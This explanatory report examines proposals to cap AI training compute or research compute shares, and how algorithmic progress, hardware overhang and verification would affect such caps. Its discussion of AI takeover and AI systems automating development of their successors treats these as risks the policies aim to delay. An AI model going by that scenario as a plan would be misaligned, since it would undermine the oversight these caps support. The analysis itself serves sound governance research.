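A developer can exceed a threshold, but under a hard cap it would have to improve its models without larger training runs. How much the cap slowed AI would depend on how many other ways there are to improve models and how much compute they need. None of the laws described so far contains such a cap, so the evidence comes from proposals, economic models and studies of past inventions.

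### What the proposals would limit

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation. The institute expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and post-training would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP.

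The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would cap training compute far below current practice. It would forbid anyone to train a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, although people could keep using existing models. Governments would track AI chips and allow clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

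Earlier proposals differ mainly in where they set the limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives much higher limits as an example, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Unlike the EU's guidelines, Aguirre would count the compute used to train a teacher model toward a distilled model's total.

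California's report recommended in November 2026 a cap on the share of each company's compute used for AI research done by AIs. Companies would report that share every quarter, and the state could limit it if it judged the risk unacceptable, according to Wiblin. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra did not mention the cap when he listed the parts of the plan he welcomed. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

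The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has quantified a similar idea. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. Capability research includes experiments, data generation, training stronger models and any inference that supports this work. In their example slowdown, its share falls to 19 percent and the customers' share rises to 51 percent. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

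| Proposal | What it limits | Limit | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run, post-training, and research into better methods | 10^24 FLOP per run | Use of existing models, specialised AI | Draft treaty |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Total training compute and speed of inference | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second | Smaller models and slower use | Proposal |
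| California's report | Share of compute for AI research done by AIs | For the state to decide | Research by people | Recommendation to the legislature |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capability research | 15 percent in their main estimate | Customers, safety research | Proposal |

### Limiting one run or a whole research budget

A cap on the size of single training runs would make models smaller but hardly limit research. At the price used earlier, the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 700 separate training runs of 10^25 FLOP, so the company could try hundreds of designs and release the best one. If Anthropic could instead spend only 15 percent of that money on capability research, it would have about $1.5 billion a quarter, enough for one run of about 10^27 FLOP and no experiments. It would have to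 choose between training a very large model and looking for better methods.

In the AI Futures Project's modelling, continuing research affects when dangerous capabilities arrive more than any single training run does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their own AI research. Lifland projects that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Both figures are medians of wide ranges, and the AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause.

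A cap set as a share of compute loosens over time, because a fixed share of a growing stock of chips also grows. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or almost fivefold a year. Cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's compute reduces the compute it gets by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total capacity grew as fast as the world's, capability research would be back to its original amount of compute in about eleven months.

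The loss of progress could be smaller than the cut suggests, because each further step in ability takes several times more compute than the one before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP that having 16 times as much compute gives a lead of about 13 months. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, a 4.3-fold cut would set progress back about seven months. That is somewhat less than Larsen and Dean's figure of a year, though no company has yet tried such a cut.

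How a laboratory divides its compute also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent in the model. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one percentage point more.

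In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the freed compute goes to customers instead. Resolving the conflict depends on how much a laboratory can improve safety with more compute, which Gan has to assume. If safety research depends more on time and human judgement than on chips, slowing capability research is more valuable than Gan's model implies.

### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Better methods erode a fixed cap just as they erode a threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years can do as much as a present run of

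equivalent compute = cap × g^(s × t)

The effect of a hard cap on compute depends partly on how much progress in methods would continue without larger training runs. If methods become three times as efficient each year and all of that progress continues, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today. If only half the progress continues, measured on a logarithmic scale, the same run would achieve what takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today.

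The factor of three rounds up the 2.83 that Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is a newer reconstruction of the same period, 2012 to 2023, and can account for only about 2.1 a year. It attributes only 12 percent of that progress, in logarithmic terms, to improvements that work equally well at any scale. The table uses this share as a low value for s.

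| Yearly gain in efficiency | All progress continues | Half continues | 12 percent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.83 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Each entry shows how much compute, in FLOP, a training run would need today to match a run at a 10^25 cap three years from now. At the newest rate of progress, developers under that cap could match today's 10^26 FLOP runs after about three years if all progress continued, or six years if half of it did. Matching today's 10^27 FLOP runs, roughly the size David Sacks gives for leading models, would take about six years in the first case and twelve in the second. Developers would regain many current abilities sooner, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

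A regulator could lower the cap every year so that the AI it permits doesn't become more capable. If AI methods became 2.1 times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after three years. The treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than two, or to less than one if the yearly gain were threefold. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They therefore want to ban research that makes AI methods more efficient, arguing that this ban is necessary even though such bans are normally a bad idea.

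Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though these models use much more compute for inference. One such change would weaken a cap as much as three years of progress at the newest rate.

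### Whether methods improve without larger runs

Three studies offer different kinds of evidence about the value of s. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also worked on the draft treaty, examined how much compute inventors used. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek adopted for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

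Researchers often need very little compute to develop an innovation. Google's researchers used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips, for the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow 250,000 times as much in one run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute because they do the same mathematics faster. Some of these still need many chips for a short test. Researchers developed ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

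Barnett then counted how many innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. Limiting an innovation's experiments to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, and so would limiting the hardware to eight H100s. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on single runs is far looser than either limit and would have stopped hardly any of this work.

The compute used to develop new methods is growing each year by a factor of about 2.5 in operations and 2.1 in hardware speed. If this continues, half of the innovations in 2028 that need a meaningful amount of compute will need at least 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at that level may slow research.

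The count treats every innovation as equal, so ruling out half of them could prevent much more or much less than half of the progress. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests on large models and anything that closed companies kept secret, so it understates how much compute the research used. However, researchers with a fixed allowance of compute would probably waste less of it.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measure individual innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer could cut training compute and still get the same performance. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts. They class both as compute-dependent, meaning that most of the benefit appears in large runs. They estimate a gain of about 1.7 each for rotary position embeddings,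 which mark the order of words, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a model within a steady range. Both of these also help small models.

They tested part of this classification on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and counted how many training steps the modified model needed to match the error an unmodified one reached after 50,000 steps. Rotary embeddings and layer normalisation each cut the compute the smaller model needed by nearly half. Combined with FlashAttention, which mainly saves time, they gave a 3.5-fold gain. Sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, made the smaller model about half as efficient as the unmodified version, but left the larger one almost as efficient.

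Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot stop it. However, improvements they classed as helping at every scale helped less on the larger model, where the combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8. They tested only two small sizes and stopped training well before the models had finished improving, so it is unclear whether the decline would continue.

Gundlach and colleagues find a stronger dependence on scale. They compared transformers with an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before 2017, and removed later refinements to see what each contributed. To reach a modest level of performance, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less, and at the compute budgets of 2017 the factor would be about 77.

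They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to an early type of transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute 2.6. Their product is roughly 3,360, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of it in logarithmic terms. Ho and colleagues had found a total of 22,000 and judged changes in how methods scale to be negligible, because their statistical model fitted the data about as well without them.

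Experiments are better evidence on this point than a fit to published results, but these have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to large models. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to how well an LSTM can be tuned, which few people have studied at scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs but suggests another possible explanation, that researchers developed methods for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a cap, they might look for and find methods that suit capped runs. Past data cannot settle this, since compute budgets grew throughout the period.

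For a cap of 10^25, a value of s as low as 12 percent seems unlikely. The cap is about 770 times the 2023 level in the extrapolation, so methods that need scale would still have plenty of compute. A value of 100 percent is also unlikely, because developers would lose the extra gain these methods give as runs get larger, and that gain was part of the measured progress. Fifty percent is a reasonable working figure, but no study has measured s. A cap of 10^22 would probably hold back methods much more.

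### Buying time

Supporters of a cap want time for safety research and for governments to prepare, and growth rates give a rough idea of how much time they could get. Training compute grows fourfold a year, and the newest estimate is that better methods add a further factor of 2.1, so effective compute grows by a factor of 8.4 a year. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would remove the growth in training compute, which is 65 percent of the yearly gain in logarithmic terms. If it also halved progress in methods, it would remove 83 percent. Six years of pretraining progress at the current rate would then take about 34 years, though new methods for post-training and inference could shorten that considerably.

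The time gained by a pause is useful only if others do not catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they insist on a treaty. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about acting alone, arguing that Chinese companies learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would slow them too.

Others doubt that slowing down is worthwhile. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would move resources away from the riskiest research only once AI-run research passed a defined danger threshold. Even then, they are not certain that the benefits would exceed the harm, particularly if governments wrote the rules badly. They recommend that the United States first develop ways to measure automated research and verify what companies report.

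### More effort on efficiency

A cap would give researchers a strong reason to get more from the permitted compute, as the naval treaty did for warship designers and chip shortages did for Chinese laboratories. Critics conclude that a cap would speed up the efficiency gains that erode it. Barnett considers this plausible and expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to methods that need less compute.

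Even without a cap, a company gains from efficient methods because it can use the savings to train a larger model. This casts doubt on the objection's premise that researchers now neglect efficiency. An uncapped company also has more chips for finding such methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that extra compute lets researchers test more ideas, and ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to innovate faster. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the best methods look unremarkable in small trials, so researchers who cannot run large trials may never recognise their value.

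A cap on single runs would therefore probably change the direction of research more than its overall speed. Researchers would have less reason to work on methods that help only above the cap and more reason to improve those that work below it. Such improvements would make AI cheaper for small companies and universities, but would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. A cap on the research budget would reduce both kinds of work, since it limits experiments.

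### Unused hardware and a sudden jump

If chip production continues while a cap limits the size of training runs, developers will have far more hardware than they are allowed to use for one model. AI researchers call this reserve an overhang. For example, if a government caps runs at their present size for three years while the compute available for a run grows fourfold a year, developers can train with 64 times as much compute as soon as the cap ends. Without the cap, they would have reached that size in steps, and regulators could have examined the models in between.

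The current AI boom began in a similar way. Second Thoughts notes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to designs for AI. A huge amount of digital text was also available. Once companies saw a use for the chips and text, AI progressed very quickly.

Methods could pile up as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates scale-dependent progress with an extreme formula:

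C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of the available algorithms, except that algorithm quality above the level of compute adds nothing until compute catches up. Both start at 1. If a cap holds compute at 1 while researchers raise algorithm quality to 10, ability stays at 1. If the government then allows compute to rise to 10, ability jumps to 100, whereas the extra compute alone would have raised it to 10.

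That jump can happen only if researchers have found the better algorithms without large runs, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to be difficult. The first developers to train above the old cap might also need several attempts before their methods worked at the new size. These difficulties would make the jump more gradual but would not remove the reserve of chips.

While a cap lasted, customers would use much of the compute that training gave up, because compute is scarce. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Revenue from these customers would lower the cost of a cap for AI companies, but it would also worsen the overhang by paying for still more chips that a company could later move to training. Larsen and Dean's plan has this drawback if it ends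 abruptly.

The simplest remedy is to raise a cap gradually. If the limit stayed level for three years and then rose fourfold each year, regulators could test each generation before the next, but developers would have a growing reserve of chips and a reason to lobby for faster increases. Governments could also restrict chip production. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They preferred to keep and monitor the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and accepted that this would let a country that left the treaty resume large training runs quickly.

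### Experiments, post-training and inference

A cap that counts only the first large training run leaves out experiments, post-training and inference, which the proposals cover in different ways. The treaty limits post-training to 10^23, a tenth of its limit for a whole run, so a developer could not use extended reinforcement learning to make an existing model much stronger. Aguirre's limit on inference speed restricts how much computation a single system can do in a given time. Larsen and Dean count experiments and internal inference towards the research share.

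Inference is the hardest use of compute to include in a cap, because the same chips, and often the same model, are used both to answer customers' questions and to do research. The draft treaty mostly avoids the problem by trying to stop training before any model becomes dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues say that once such a model exists, or one that can automate much of AI research, governments must also control how people use it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Wiblin cites evidence that AIs could reach that point soon and begin to do essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027.

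Companies or governments might also hide or misreport their compute, so every cap depends on outside verification. Such verification could keep the error to about 6 percent, according to an estimate in the audit supplement to Larsen and Dean's plan.

Honest companies would still need a definition of research. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they concede that they can't define the boundary precisely. Suppose a safety team finds a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. This also makes the model more useful, so the experiments count towards the 15 percent. A company already at the limit would have to cut other capability research to continue the experiments, and it might drop the safety work instead.
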